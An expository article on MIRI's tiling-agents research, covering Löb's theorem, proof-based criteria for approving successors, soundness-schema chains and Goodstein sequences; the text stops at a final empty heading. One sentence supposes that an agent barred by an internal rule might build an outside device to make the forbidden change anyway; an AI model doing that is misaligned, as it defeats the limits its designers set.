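# Tiling agents: how a proof-based agent can approve successors that share its goal

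## Background: agents that build successors, and the limits of formal proof

A tiling agent is a mathematical model of an agent that builds a successor of nearly its own design, but only after proving that doing so serves its goal. The successor can build another agent under the same condition, and so on, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (October 2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted to know how an agent that acts only on proof can trust another agent whose reasoning is as strong as its own. A theorem of logic prevents the agent from trusting the other's proofs simply because both use the same methods of proof, and most of the work on tiling agents consists of attempts to get around this theorem.

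Yudkowsky had raised the problem before the paper, in a 2011 talk. *So You Want to Save the World* drew on that talk for the point that existing decision theories run into trouble with Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Benja Fallenstein tried a first way around the problem in August 2012, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined their own approach with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and again at a second workshop in April 2013. Yudkowsky announced an early draft of the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, and by July MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) listed it among six research papers released that year. The version dated October followed. Another workshop in December 2013 produced a set of short technical notes, including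 Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, which reports joint work with Christiano.

### Why an agent would build another agent

Suppose an agent has a goal and can build machines. It could build a second agent with the same goal, more memory and faster processors. This may well be the best action open to it, since the second agent will find plans that the first would have missed, but it may also be the worst if the second agent turns out to pursue a slightly different goal.

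The model can treat rewriting one's own code as an ordinary action. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, define an action as fixing both what the agent does to the outside world (moving a robot's arm, say) and the internal state it will be in afterwards. Every action therefore picks a successor, even if it leaves the code unchanged. The agent's future self is part of the environment, and the agent has to establish that this part will behave well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, instead assumes that its later versions will go on maximizing expected utility. An agent without that assumption can evaluate a drastic change, such as spreading itself over many computers, with the same tools it uses to evaluate making no change.

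Because a program can refer to its own source code, a technique called quining, one could give the agent a special rule to accept any program that it recognizes as equivalent to itself. Commenters under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* found versions of this rule that do well on Fallenstein's toy problem. One reply objected that the known versions handle "modify self" differently from "do something in environment". An agent with such a rule could accept its own next version but have no grounds for accepting the same design built separately from transistors.

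### Trusting what one cannot predict

A parent can check a simple successor by simulating it. But if the parent could compute in advance exactly what a more capable successor would do in every situation, it could do the same thinking itself and wouldn't need the successor's superior abilities. Checking case by case also requires the parent to cover every combination of the successor's sensor readings, its actions and the states of the world, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the successor's size. A successor with a hundred on-off sensors has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30. The parent could verify only agents far smaller than itself this way.

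People can trust machines they cannot predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not foresee its moves. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes it, they could still justifiably believe that it was playing to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games. A thinker is in the same position with its own future thoughts. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player who spends another minute on a move without knowing what they will think, only that their thoughts will be aimed at winning.

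Tiling agents theory turns this into a restriction on how the parent may reason. The parent may prove that a statement holds for every action the successor might take, but the proof may not depend on which action the successor will take. The usual wording is that the successor's actions and sensor readings appear only inside quantifiers, the logician's term for "for every" and "there is". Since the April 2013 workshop, this restriction has been called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

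Even under this restriction, the parent can learn facts that hold for all of the successor's actions without knowing what any particular action will be. For instance, it can read the successor's code and establish that the motors never move until a proof checker has accepted a proof that the movement serves the goal.

### Why proof

Engineers mostly test their programs and rarely prove anything about them. In his announcement, Yudkowsky argues for proof here because an agent may rewrite itself a great many times. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand of them. Proofs don't accumulate risk this way, because if the axioms are true, everything proved from them is true, no matter how many results there are. Proofs are also feasible here because a rewrite takes place inside a computer chip,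 one of the few environments predictable enough for them to apply.

The model is not a design for a real AI. The announcement calls its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and says that first-order logic, the ordinary logic of quantifiers that the paper uses, is a poor way to describe most real environments. Yudkowsky defends the model with an analogy to chess. A program that plays perfectly given infinite computing power is far from Deep Blue, but someone who cannot describe even that program has misunderstood something about the game. He adds that nobody can be certain the analogy applies to self-modifying AI.

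A commenter on the announcement argued that there are endless ways to model a self-improving AI, and that one might as well model it on the Chinese economy or on a chess program that tunes its own scoring rules. The chance that work on any one model will matter is then tiny. Yudkowsky answered that a first formalism is useful because it makes its own failures easy to state. For example, this one relies on the fact that a proved statement stays proved whatever else one learns, whereas new information can change a probability. That seems a sound defense of using the model to expose a difficulty, but it does not show that the difficulty will affect real systems. Fallenstein and Soares, who also call the reliance on formal logic unrealistic, have some evidence that the difficulty is not limited to proofs. Christiano and others had built a system that used probabilities to avoid the problem, but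 it was subject to a paradox of almost the same form as one that affects proof-based agents.

### Theories, and proofs as numbers

A formal theory is a set of axioms in a precise language, with rules of inference, such that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. "T ⊢ φ" means that the theory T proves the sentence φ. Later sections use three theories. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms for addition and multiplication, plus induction: if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is far stronger than PA, and ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes this set theory as more than enough for all ordinary mathematics.

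PA is only about numbers, but we can use it to reason about proofs. A proof is a finite string of symbols, which we can code as a number, much as a computer stores a text file in binary. "The number n codes a proof of φ in T" is then an arithmetical property of n. For each particular n, a machine can check whether the property holds, and PA can prove the correct answer. We write □_T φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Unlike T ⊢ φ, which is a statement about T made from outside T, □_T φ is a sentence of arithmetic that T itself may or may not prove.

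A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the ordinary numbers is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are unsound, which matters for tiling agents. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it gives a theory that is unsound but still consistent. The new theory is unsound because the axiom is false, and it is consistent because PA cannot refute the axiom (by Gödel's second theorem, below). It proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not.

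Logicians make sense of such a theory through its models, which are the structures in which all its axioms hold. The ordinary numbers are the standard model of PA, but PA also has nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and further elements larger than all of them. To see that these exist, add to PA a new symbol K and the infinitely many axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those, so no proof can reach a contradiction. A theory without contradictions always has a model, and in a model of this one K is larger than every ordinary number. The theory "PA plus PA is inconsistent" has only nonstandard models, and the "proof of a contradiction" in them has a nonstandard code number, so nobody could write it down.

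### Two forms of sentence

A Π1 sentence has the form "for every number n, P(n)", where P is a property a machine can check for each n. Fallenstein gives the example of a goal not to destroy the world, stated as "for every time t, the world is not destroyed before t". This assumes that a computer could in principle calculate what happens up to any given time. The statement that a theory T is consistent is also a Π1 sentence, since it amounts to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

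A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number n such that P(n)". For example, an agent's goal might be "somebody presses the button at some time", which is Σ1, as is □_T φ.

PA can prove any true Σ1 sentence by naming a suitable number and checking it, and can refute any false Π1 sentence by checking a counterexample. A consistent theory containing PA therefore never proves a false Π1 sentence, because it would also prove the counterexample and contradict itself. But a consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence, as the strange theory above shows. An agent that reasons in a consistent but unsound theory can be right whenever it proves that something never happens, and still prove that the button gets pressed at some time even though nobody ever presses it.

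### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be a theory with mechanically checkable axioms that contains PA, as ZFC in effect does. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives both theorems from three facts about provability in T, which hold for all sentences φ and χ:

1. If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □_T φ.
2. T ⊢ □_T(φ → χ) → (□_T φ → □_T χ).
3. T ⊢ □_T φ → □_T □_T φ.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□_T(0 = 1), the sentence that expresses T's consistency.

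Löb's theorem, from 1955: for any sentence φ, if T ⊢ □_T φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb's result is the more surprising of the two. A consistent theory T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those φ that T already proves, whereas one would expect a good theory to prove it for every φ.

The proof resembles an old paradox, which the textbook illustrates with Santa Claus. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it cannot define truth, but it can define provability. Gödel's diagonal method yields a sentence S such that T ⊢ S ↔ (□_T S → φ). Now assume that T ⊢ □_T φ → φ.

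1. A proof of S gives a proof of □_T S → φ, and by fact 3 it also gives a proof of □_T S. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T ⊢ □_T S → □_T φ.
2. With the assumption, T ⊢ □_T S → φ.
3. But that is equivalent to S. So T ⊢ S, and by fact 1, T ⊢ □_T S.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give T ⊢ φ.

Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Since 0 = 1 is refutable, "T does not prove 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If T proves this conditional, then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1.

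A theory's proof of its own consistency would give little assurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The consequence for other theories matters more. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so no weaker theory can prove it either. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove that its successor's set theory is consistent.

The parent wants to infer "this action serves the goal" from "the successor has proved that this action serves the goal", which requires more than the consistency of the successor's theory. The soundness schema of T would permit this step. It contains, for each formula φ, the axiom "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". Someone who trusts T will believe all these axioms, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, since it limits only what T can derive. But T is inconsistent if it contains its own soundness schema.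 It then proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can write down an extension of ZFC that includes its own soundness schema, but that the extension is inconsistent for the same reason.

Leaving out 0 = 1 and keeping only the instances an agent would use doesn't help either. Suppose an agent's theory included, for every possible rewrite of its code, the axiom "if this theory proves the rewrite harmless, then it is harmless". Then, by Löb's theorem, the agent could prove every rewrite harmless, including the ones that would ruin it.

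## The 2013 rule for acting and for approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start with about the simplest agent that could build a successor. It has one goal, G, which an outcome either satisfies or doesn't, and it lives in a deterministic environment whose starting state it knows completely. It can work out everything by calculation, so it needs no sensors at this stage, but it has difficulty trusting another agent's calculations.

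### The criterion of action

Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons, and let do(b) be the sentence "action b takes place". The criterion of action is then:

The agent performs b only if it has found a proof in T of do(b) → G.

Anyone who believes that T is sound can see why this rule is safe. If the agent performs b, then T proves do(b) → G, so that sentence is true, and since do(b) is also true, G follows. The argument also covers the case where T proves that the agent will never perform b. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so T would also prove do(b) → G, and the rule would allow b. But if the agent then performed b, T would have proved a falsehood, which a sound theory cannot do.

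The rule determines which actions the agent may take, but not which of them it picks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contrasts such agents with utility maximizers because these agents have a statement to make true but no scale for comparing the ways of making it true.

The rule is too strict for building a successor. The successor follows the same rule, so it will do nothing until it finds a proof, and it may never find one. The parent cannot tell in advance whether the successor will find one without doing the search itself. At best, the parent can prove that the successor will achieve G if it acts at all, which does not prove that building the successor leads to G.

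Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a null outcome, ∅, the harmless default that results if no agent acts. The widened criterion allows the agent to perform b only if it has found a proof in T of do(b) → (∅ ∨ G), where ∨ means "or". The successor must also use the widened criterion. With the original one, it could act on the world but would face the same problem as its parent when it tried to build its own successor.

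The drawback of this change is that a parent can now approve a machine that will never do anything, since building one also leads to "∅ or G". The criterion keeps out harmful successors, but the parent needs some other way to prefer useful ones. The criterion also assumes that doing nothing is tolerable.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, by the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), deals with idle successors without using a null outcome. It assumes that the parent can prove the successor will act in some way. Weaver notes that this could be trivial if everyone knows a brute-force method of reaching the goal and the successor's job is to look for a faster one. Otherwise, one could redefine the goal to accept an exhaustive search that finds nothing. This redefinition amounts to putting ∅ inside G.

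### The parent's proof

Suppose the parent reasons in T and the successor in a theory T′. Let "built" be the sentence "the parent builds this successor", and let b range over all the actions the successor could take. The parent's proof has five lines:

1. T ⊢ built → for every b, do(b) → □_T′(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)).
2. T ⊢ for every b, □_T′(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)) → (do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)).
3. T ⊢ built → for every b, do(b) → (∅ ∨ G).
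4. T ⊢ built → (if the successor performs no action, then ∅).
5. T ⊢ built → (∅ ∨ G).

The parent gets line 1 by inspecting the successor's code, which lets the motors move only after a proof in T′ of the required sentence. Line 1 describes only the successor's machinery, so it would hold even if T′ contained a false axiom, such as one stating that flipping any switch cures all diseases.

Line 2 goes from the existence of a proof to the truth of its conclusion. It is an instance of the soundness schema for T′, with "if action number x takes place, then ∅ or G" as the formula φ(x). The parent needs the version with a variable because it doesn't know which action the successor will choose.

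Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. If the successor performs b, then by line 1 it has a proof that b leads to ∅ or G, and by line 2 what it has proved is true, so ∅ or G results. Line 4 holds because the parent knows that the environment ends up in the null outcome if no one acts on it. The successor either performs some action or performs none, and line 5 follows in both cases. Line 5 is what the widened criterion requires before the parent may build anything. The design tiles because the successor could later go through the same five lines about a successor of its own.

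If both agents use the same theory, so that T′ = T, only line 2 fails. The parent can still inspect the code, still knows what happens if nobody acts, and can still combine the lines. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves do(b) → (∅ ∨ G), then do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)" for a particular b only if T already proves do(b) → (∅ ∨ G). So before the parent could rely on the successor's proofs, it would have to show, for every action open to the successor, that the action is harmless or that the successor will never take it. The Löbian obstacle is that the parent wanted to draw this conclusion from the successor's proofs.

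This is awkward because the agent's designers used the same argument. They saw that the agent acts only on proofs and concluded that its actions would be good. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify a successor of the same architecture with that argument. The designers could make it because they believe that T is sound, but the agent can only use what T proves.

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each agent must prove that the next one uses a consistent theory. This is necessary, but for a goal such as "somebody presses the button at some time", line 2 also requires the successor's theory to be sound.

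Approving a successor is also harder than accepting a single theorem from it. If the parent only wants help with one theorem, it can check the proof itself. A successor that acts on its own will rely on proofs the parent never sees, so the parent has to vouch beforehand for every judgment the successor might make. Weaver points out that one could avoid this by forbidding the successor to act and using it only to prove theorems. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

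### Two registers

The paper illustrates the rule with two registers, memory cells that hold one number each. The goal is for the two numbers to add to 8 and multiply to 12, which 2 and 6 do. Suppose a correct pair pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays $0, and writing any other pair costs $1,000. Then G is the $20 outcome and ∅ is the $0 outcome.

If the parent writes to the registers itself, the original criterion is enough. The parent can prove that after it writes 2 and 6 the registers will contain 2 and 6, that 2 + 6 = 8 and that 2 × 6 = 12. It cannot give such a proof for 3 and 5, because their product is 15.

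Suppose the parent instead builds a successor that searches for suitable numbers. The parent proves from the successor's code that, for all x and y, the successor writes x and y only after proving that this leads to ∅ or G. If the parent may assume that T′ is sound, then whatever the successor writes leads to ∅ or G. If the successor writes nothing, the registers stay as they were. Building the successor therefore brings in either $20 or $0, and the $1,000 loss cannot happen. The parent proves this without solving the equations or using the numbers 2 and 6.

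A real parent would just solve the equations, or run the successor's program and see what it writes. The registers stand in for a problem too hard for the parent.

When both agents use T, the parent can prove that if the successor loses $1,000, then T is inconsistent. Suppose the successor writes 3 and 5. Then it has found a proof in T that writing 3 and 5 leads to ∅ or G. But T also proves that writing 3 and 5 leads to neither, since 15 is not 12, so T proves that the successor does not write them. T can also prove that the successor does write them, by following its computation step by step, so T proves a contradiction. The parent can carry out this whole argument within T, for all the wrong pairs at once. To conclude that the successor will not lose the money, the parent would also have to prove in T that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent.

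Consistency would be enough in this example, because a finite calculation shows whether a given pair is right. This argument does not apply to the button, because no finite calculation refutes the claim that somebody will eventually press it.

### Three principles behind the obstacle

The obstacle comes from combining three principles, each of which seems reasonable. The Vingean principle is that the parent reasons about the successor's actions only in general terms. The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve successors very similar to itself. The naturalistic principle is that an agent is part of the world, so it should judge building another agent by the same criterion as any other action. An agent can avoid the obstacle by violating one of these principles, but doing so has drawbacks.

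Without the Vingean principle, the parent could simulate the successor, see it write 2 and 6, and prove that this achieves the goal. It would not need to rely on the successor's proofs. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), gives an example of how easy approval becomes in this case. They study agents that maximize expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy, an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. They assume that only outward behavior affects the payoff, so a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does as well as one that pretends to and then behaves as if it had. Every policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equally good counterpart without it, and the agent never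 strictly prefers to change itself.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because it involves only one decision, so no agent has to trust another. They also prove a theorem for a version in which the agent chooses one action at a time. This theorem further assumes that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own. They object that this amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The objection is fair. Much like line 2 of the 2013 proof, the assumption supplies the trust that the theorem was supposed to explain.

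Without the tiling principle, the successor could use a weaker theory than its parent. T can contain the soundness schema of a weaker theory, so line 2 would hold, but the theory would get weaker with each generation. The principle matters because most rewrites are small. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact. If it cannot approve a near-copy of itself, it cannot approve even an obviously harmless change, such as a faster sorting routine.

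Without the naturalistic principle, an agent could use one criterion for actions in the outside world and another for changes to its own code. This avoids the obstacle but requires a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. A new processor, for example, starts outside the agent and becomes part of it. And if the internal rule prohibits some change, the agent might build an external device that makes the change for it, as long as the external rule allows it.

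Commenters on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also tried to draw the boundary. One remarked that any agent that takes in information is modifying itself all the time. Another proposed an AI with a fixed thinking algorithm, a fixed decision algorithm that contains the goal, and a database of beliefs that can change. This AI could not overwrite its own reasoning by mistake, but the commenter conceded that the goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs, which can change. So even if the code is protected from rewriting, what it refers to can still change.

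### What a full solution should provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a solution to do more than let an agent build one successor. Most obviously, a parent should be able to approve a successor that can approve another, and so on without end, while the theories the agents use never fall below some fixed strength.

They also want the agent's general beliefs to be coherent. Suppose the agent can act only if some property A holds of every number. T may prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, one at a time, but not the general statement. This need not be a fault. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s. One can check this for any given n, but there may be no single reason why it holds for all n. It is stranger if the agent has also proved that T proves every instance, because the agent then knows that a proof exists for each number but still cannot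 conclude that A holds of all of them.

The agent should also be able to trust its own code. Weaver describes a machine that has a short proof that some sentence is provable, and even a program that would generate the full proof. If the full proof is too long for the machine to write out, the machine is not allowed to act on the sentence, because its criterion requires the proof itself.

Finally, the agent should trust an outside copy of its own prover as much as it trusts itself. In Weaver's version, the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and reports when it has proved a certain sentence. The report shows that the sentence is provable, but the machine cannot act on that alone. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Both of Weaver's cases could be resolved by changing the criterion so that a proof that a proof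 exists also lets the agent act. This would not help with general beliefs, because a general statement may be unprovable even when each of its instances is known to be provable.

The 2013 paper claims to achieve unlimited trust and coherent general beliefs. But an agent that uses the paper's infinite sequence of theories cannot trust its own code or an exact copy of its prover, because each theory proves the soundness of the next one and not its own.

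The claim about general beliefs cannot be right in its plainest form. Suppose we want a theory S with the property that whenever S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms that contains PA has this property. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can reason as follows about any n:

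1. If n does not code such a proof, a finite check confirms this, so S proves A(n).
2. If n does code such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

So S proves that, for every n, it proves A(n). If S had the desired property, it would also prove that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S, which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, S can prove this only if it is inconsistent.

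A weaker property holds with two theories. Suppose T contains the soundness schema of a different theory T′. If T proves that T′ proves every instance A(n), then T can apply the schema to all the instances at once and conclude that A(n) holds for every n. A parent can therefore have coherent general beliefs about what its successor can prove, though not about what the parent itself can prove.

### Sensors

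The parent's proof treats T′ as a fixed theory that the parent can write down in advance. This assumption fails when the successor relies on sensor readings. Suppose nobody knows the required sum and product until the successor is running and reads them from a display. If the display shows 8 and 12, the successor should write 2 and 6, and if it shows 9 and 20, it should write 4 and 5. T′ alone does not prove that either action is right, because the successor also needs the displayed numbers as a premise. Line 1 of the parent's proof is then false, since the successor will act on sentences that it cannot prove in T′ alone.

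One repair is to include the sensor readings in what the successor must prove. Let s be a sentence describing everything the successor's sensors show. The successor may perform b only if it has proved (s ∧ do(b)) → (∅ ∨ G), where ∧ means "and". If the parent verifies this for every possible combination of readings, it can trust the successor as before. But that requires case-by-case checking again, which is impossible with more than a few sensors.

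An engineer would instead check that the sensor is accurate, so that the successor records "the sum is 8" only when the display shows 8. She would then conclude that whatever the successor infers from accurate records is as reliable as the rest of its reasoning. To reason this way, the parent must be able to express that adding true sentences to the successor's axioms does no harm. This claim covers every sentence the successor might ever learn or derive, so the parent needs a general notion of truth. The soundness schema doesn't provide one, because it has a separate axiom for each formula. Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own entire language.

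But set theory can define what is true in a particular structure if that structure is a set. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff represent the environment by a set τ, the "territory". We write τ ⊨ φ for "φ is true in τ" and define it piece by piece. For example, "φ and χ" is true in τ if both φ and χ are, and "for every x, φ(x)" is true in τ if φ holds of every element of τ. The parent then has to prove a single statement: for every sentence φ about the territory, if it is true in τ that the successor believes φ, then φ is true in τ.

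The proof starts from the successor's original axioms, which are true in τ. Its sensors add a reading to its beliefs only if the reading is true in τ, and its rules of inference never lead from true sentences to a false one in any structure. So everything the successor concludes is true in τ, including the conclusion that its action leads to ∅ or G. The parent can check each sensor's accuracy separately instead of going through the combinations.

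The parent has to distinguish between the world, its own description of the world, and the successor's description. Similarly, a programmer writing code for a thermostat thinks about both the temperature of the room and the variable that is supposed to hold it, and by "the thermostat works" she means in part that the two match. The parent has to prove that all of the successor's beliefs match the world in this way. The successor's memory is part of the environment, so facts about what it believes are also facts about τ.

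This repair needs a strong theory, and it brings back the problem of unequal strength one generation earlier. The parent reasons in a set theory such as ZF so that it can define truth in τ. The agent that built the parent must show that the parent's beliefs, which are about sets in general, are true. To use the same method, it must prove that some set is a model of ZF. ZF cannot prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency. The parent's builder must therefore use ZF+1, which is ZF with a layer of soundness axioms added, and the agent before that must use ZF+2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that one of their methods for obtaining unlimited trust would probably work here too, but they did not write out a proof.

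Fallenstein and Soares handle observations more simply. In their model, the successor makes one observation from a finite list and then takes one action. The sentence it has to prove contains the observation and the action as variables, so the parent can cover all the cases with one instance of the soundness schema. The model even allows some probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the successor no longer observes and then acts. But it requires a complete list of possible observations and a set-theoretic definition of how good each action is after each observation. The 2013 approach is meant for cases where nobody has listed what the successor might come to know.

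Neither version explains where its premises about the outside world come from. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that an agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but proofs about a goal in the environment depend on arbitrary prior assumptions about how probable various observations are. In the set-theoretic version, the parent proves that the successor's sensors are accurate, but this conclusion is reliable only if the parent's axioms about how the sensors work are correct.

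MIRI's abstract for the paper calls its treatment of probabilistic environments "very crude". One difficulty is that adding sensor readings as axioms can make the successor's theory inconsistent. If the theory assigns an event a probability of 0.7 and a reading later adds the axiom that the probability is 1, the theory proves that 0.7 = 1. The paper avoids this by assigning no probabilities in advance and requiring the successor to observe every uncertain variable before it acts.

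## Chains of weaker and weaker theories

Line 2 of the parent's proof fails when both agents reason in the same theory, so the simplest repair is to give the parent a stronger theory than its successor. Given a base theory T, such as PA or ZFC, let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema of T, let T+2 be T+1 plus the soundness schema of T+1, and so on.

A parent that reasons in T+7 can approve a successor that reasons in T+6, because line 2 then follows from the parent's own axioms. That successor can approve one that uses T+5, and so on until the seventh successor, which uses T itself. The seventh successor can still act on the world, but it has no soundness axioms, so it cannot approve an eighth. Fallenstein and Soares describe this as an agent that can rewrite itself only seven times.

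The added axioms are safe if the base theory is. If everything PA proves about the numbers is true, then the axioms of PA+1 are true, and so is everything PA+1 proves. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. For ZFC, Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of every layer from the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove one exists. Logicians usually assume the same thing to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

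The designers could start with 10^100 layers instead of seven. No physical agent would ever run out, so the limit on the number of rewrites may not matter much in practice. But every approval uses up a layer, however trivial the change. If leaving the code alone also counts as choosing a successor, an agent that justified each choice this way would lose a layer just by waiting. The tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve an exact copy of itself, and no agent in the line can do this. Each successor is also weaker than its parent, because T+7 proves that T+6 is consistent, which T+6 itself cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem.

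### Counting down from infinity

Ordinals extend the whole numbers. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2 and much larger ordinals. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, use a standard method for adding layers of soundness axioms along the ordinals. Applied to the full soundness schema, this method defines T+α as T together with the soundness schemas of T+β for all β smaller than α.

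T+ω therefore contains the soundness schemas of T, T+1, T+2 and every later finite stage. An agent that uses T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+n for any whole number n, so the designers don't have to fix the number of generations in advance. The agent has to fix it when it builds its first successor, and the number then goes down with each generation as before. If the first agent uses T+(ω·2), it can pick some n and build a successor that uses T+(ω+n), and n generations after that successor, an agent that uses T+ω can pick another number.

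Larger ordinals allow more such choices, but the line always ends, because any non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member. If a line of successors went on forever, each with a smaller ordinal than its parent, one of those ordinals would be the smallest. But the agent with that ordinal would also have a successor with a smaller one, which is impossible.

### A theorem that PA+1 proves and PA does not

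When an agent gives up a layer, it loses the ability to prove a statement about formal proofs, such as the consistency of T+6. Goodstein sequences show that it also loses an ordinary statement about whole numbers. Perhaps no practical decision depends on the consistency of T+6.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents, and any exponents inside them, written in the same way. Replacing every 2 by a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written in powers of 3 in the same way, then replacing every 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the number after it, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2^2, the next number is 3^3 − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

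Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, presents the proof, which replaces the base with ω throughout:

- 4 = 2^2 becomes ω^ω.
- 26 = 3^2·2 + 3·2 + 2 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 4^2·2 + 4·2 + 1 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1.

Changing the base from 3 to 4 keeps the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence that never reached 0 would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. So Goodstein sequences end for the same reason that a line of agents with decreasing ordinals does.

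PA can prove of any particular starting number that its sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Rathjen traces the reason to Gerhard Gentzen's work in the 1930s. The ordinals in the proof all lie below one called ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen showed that PA is consistent if no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ goes down forever, counting only sequences that a certain simple kind of program can compute. PA can carry out his argument, so if it could also prove that no such sequence goes down forever, it would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. Goodstein's work links these descending sequences to a broader class of Goodstein sequences, in which the base may increase by more than 1 at each step. Rathjen extends the link to ordinary Goodstein sequences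 by stretching a descending sequence until it goes down slowly enough.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use Goodstein sequences to illustrate what a successor loses, but their draft marks as unchecked the claim that PA+1 proves the general statement. The claim is correct, and the proof is short once Gentzen's results are in place:

1. PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀. As Anton Freund points out in *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020), PA can also prove that it does so.
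2. PA therefore proves that, for every m, PA proves that the sequence starting from m reaches 0.
3. PA+1 has the axiom "for every m, if PA proves that the sequence starting from m reaches 0, then it does".
4. So PA+1 proves that the sequence reaches 0 for every m.

Line 2 is necessary in PA+1 because a separate proof for each m would not be enough. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) uses the same pattern for a very fast-growing function. PA proves that for every x there is a PA proof that the function has a value at x, but PA cannot prove that the function has a value at every x.

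The claim also follows from equivalences listed in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (Cheng, 2024). PA proves that several statements, including the termination of Goodstein sequences, are each equivalent to "every Σ1 sentence that PA proves is true". PA's soundness schema implies that statement, so PA+1 proves all of them.

The difference could affect what an agent does. Suppose a machine computes the Goodstein sequence of whatever number a user types in and switches itself off when the sequence reaches 0, and the goal is that the machine always switches off eventually. A parent that reasons in PA+1 can prove, before anyone types a number, that installing the machine achieves the goal. A successor that reasons in PA can prove the result only for one number at a time, so it has to wait for the user's number.

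### An infinite sequence of soundness axioms

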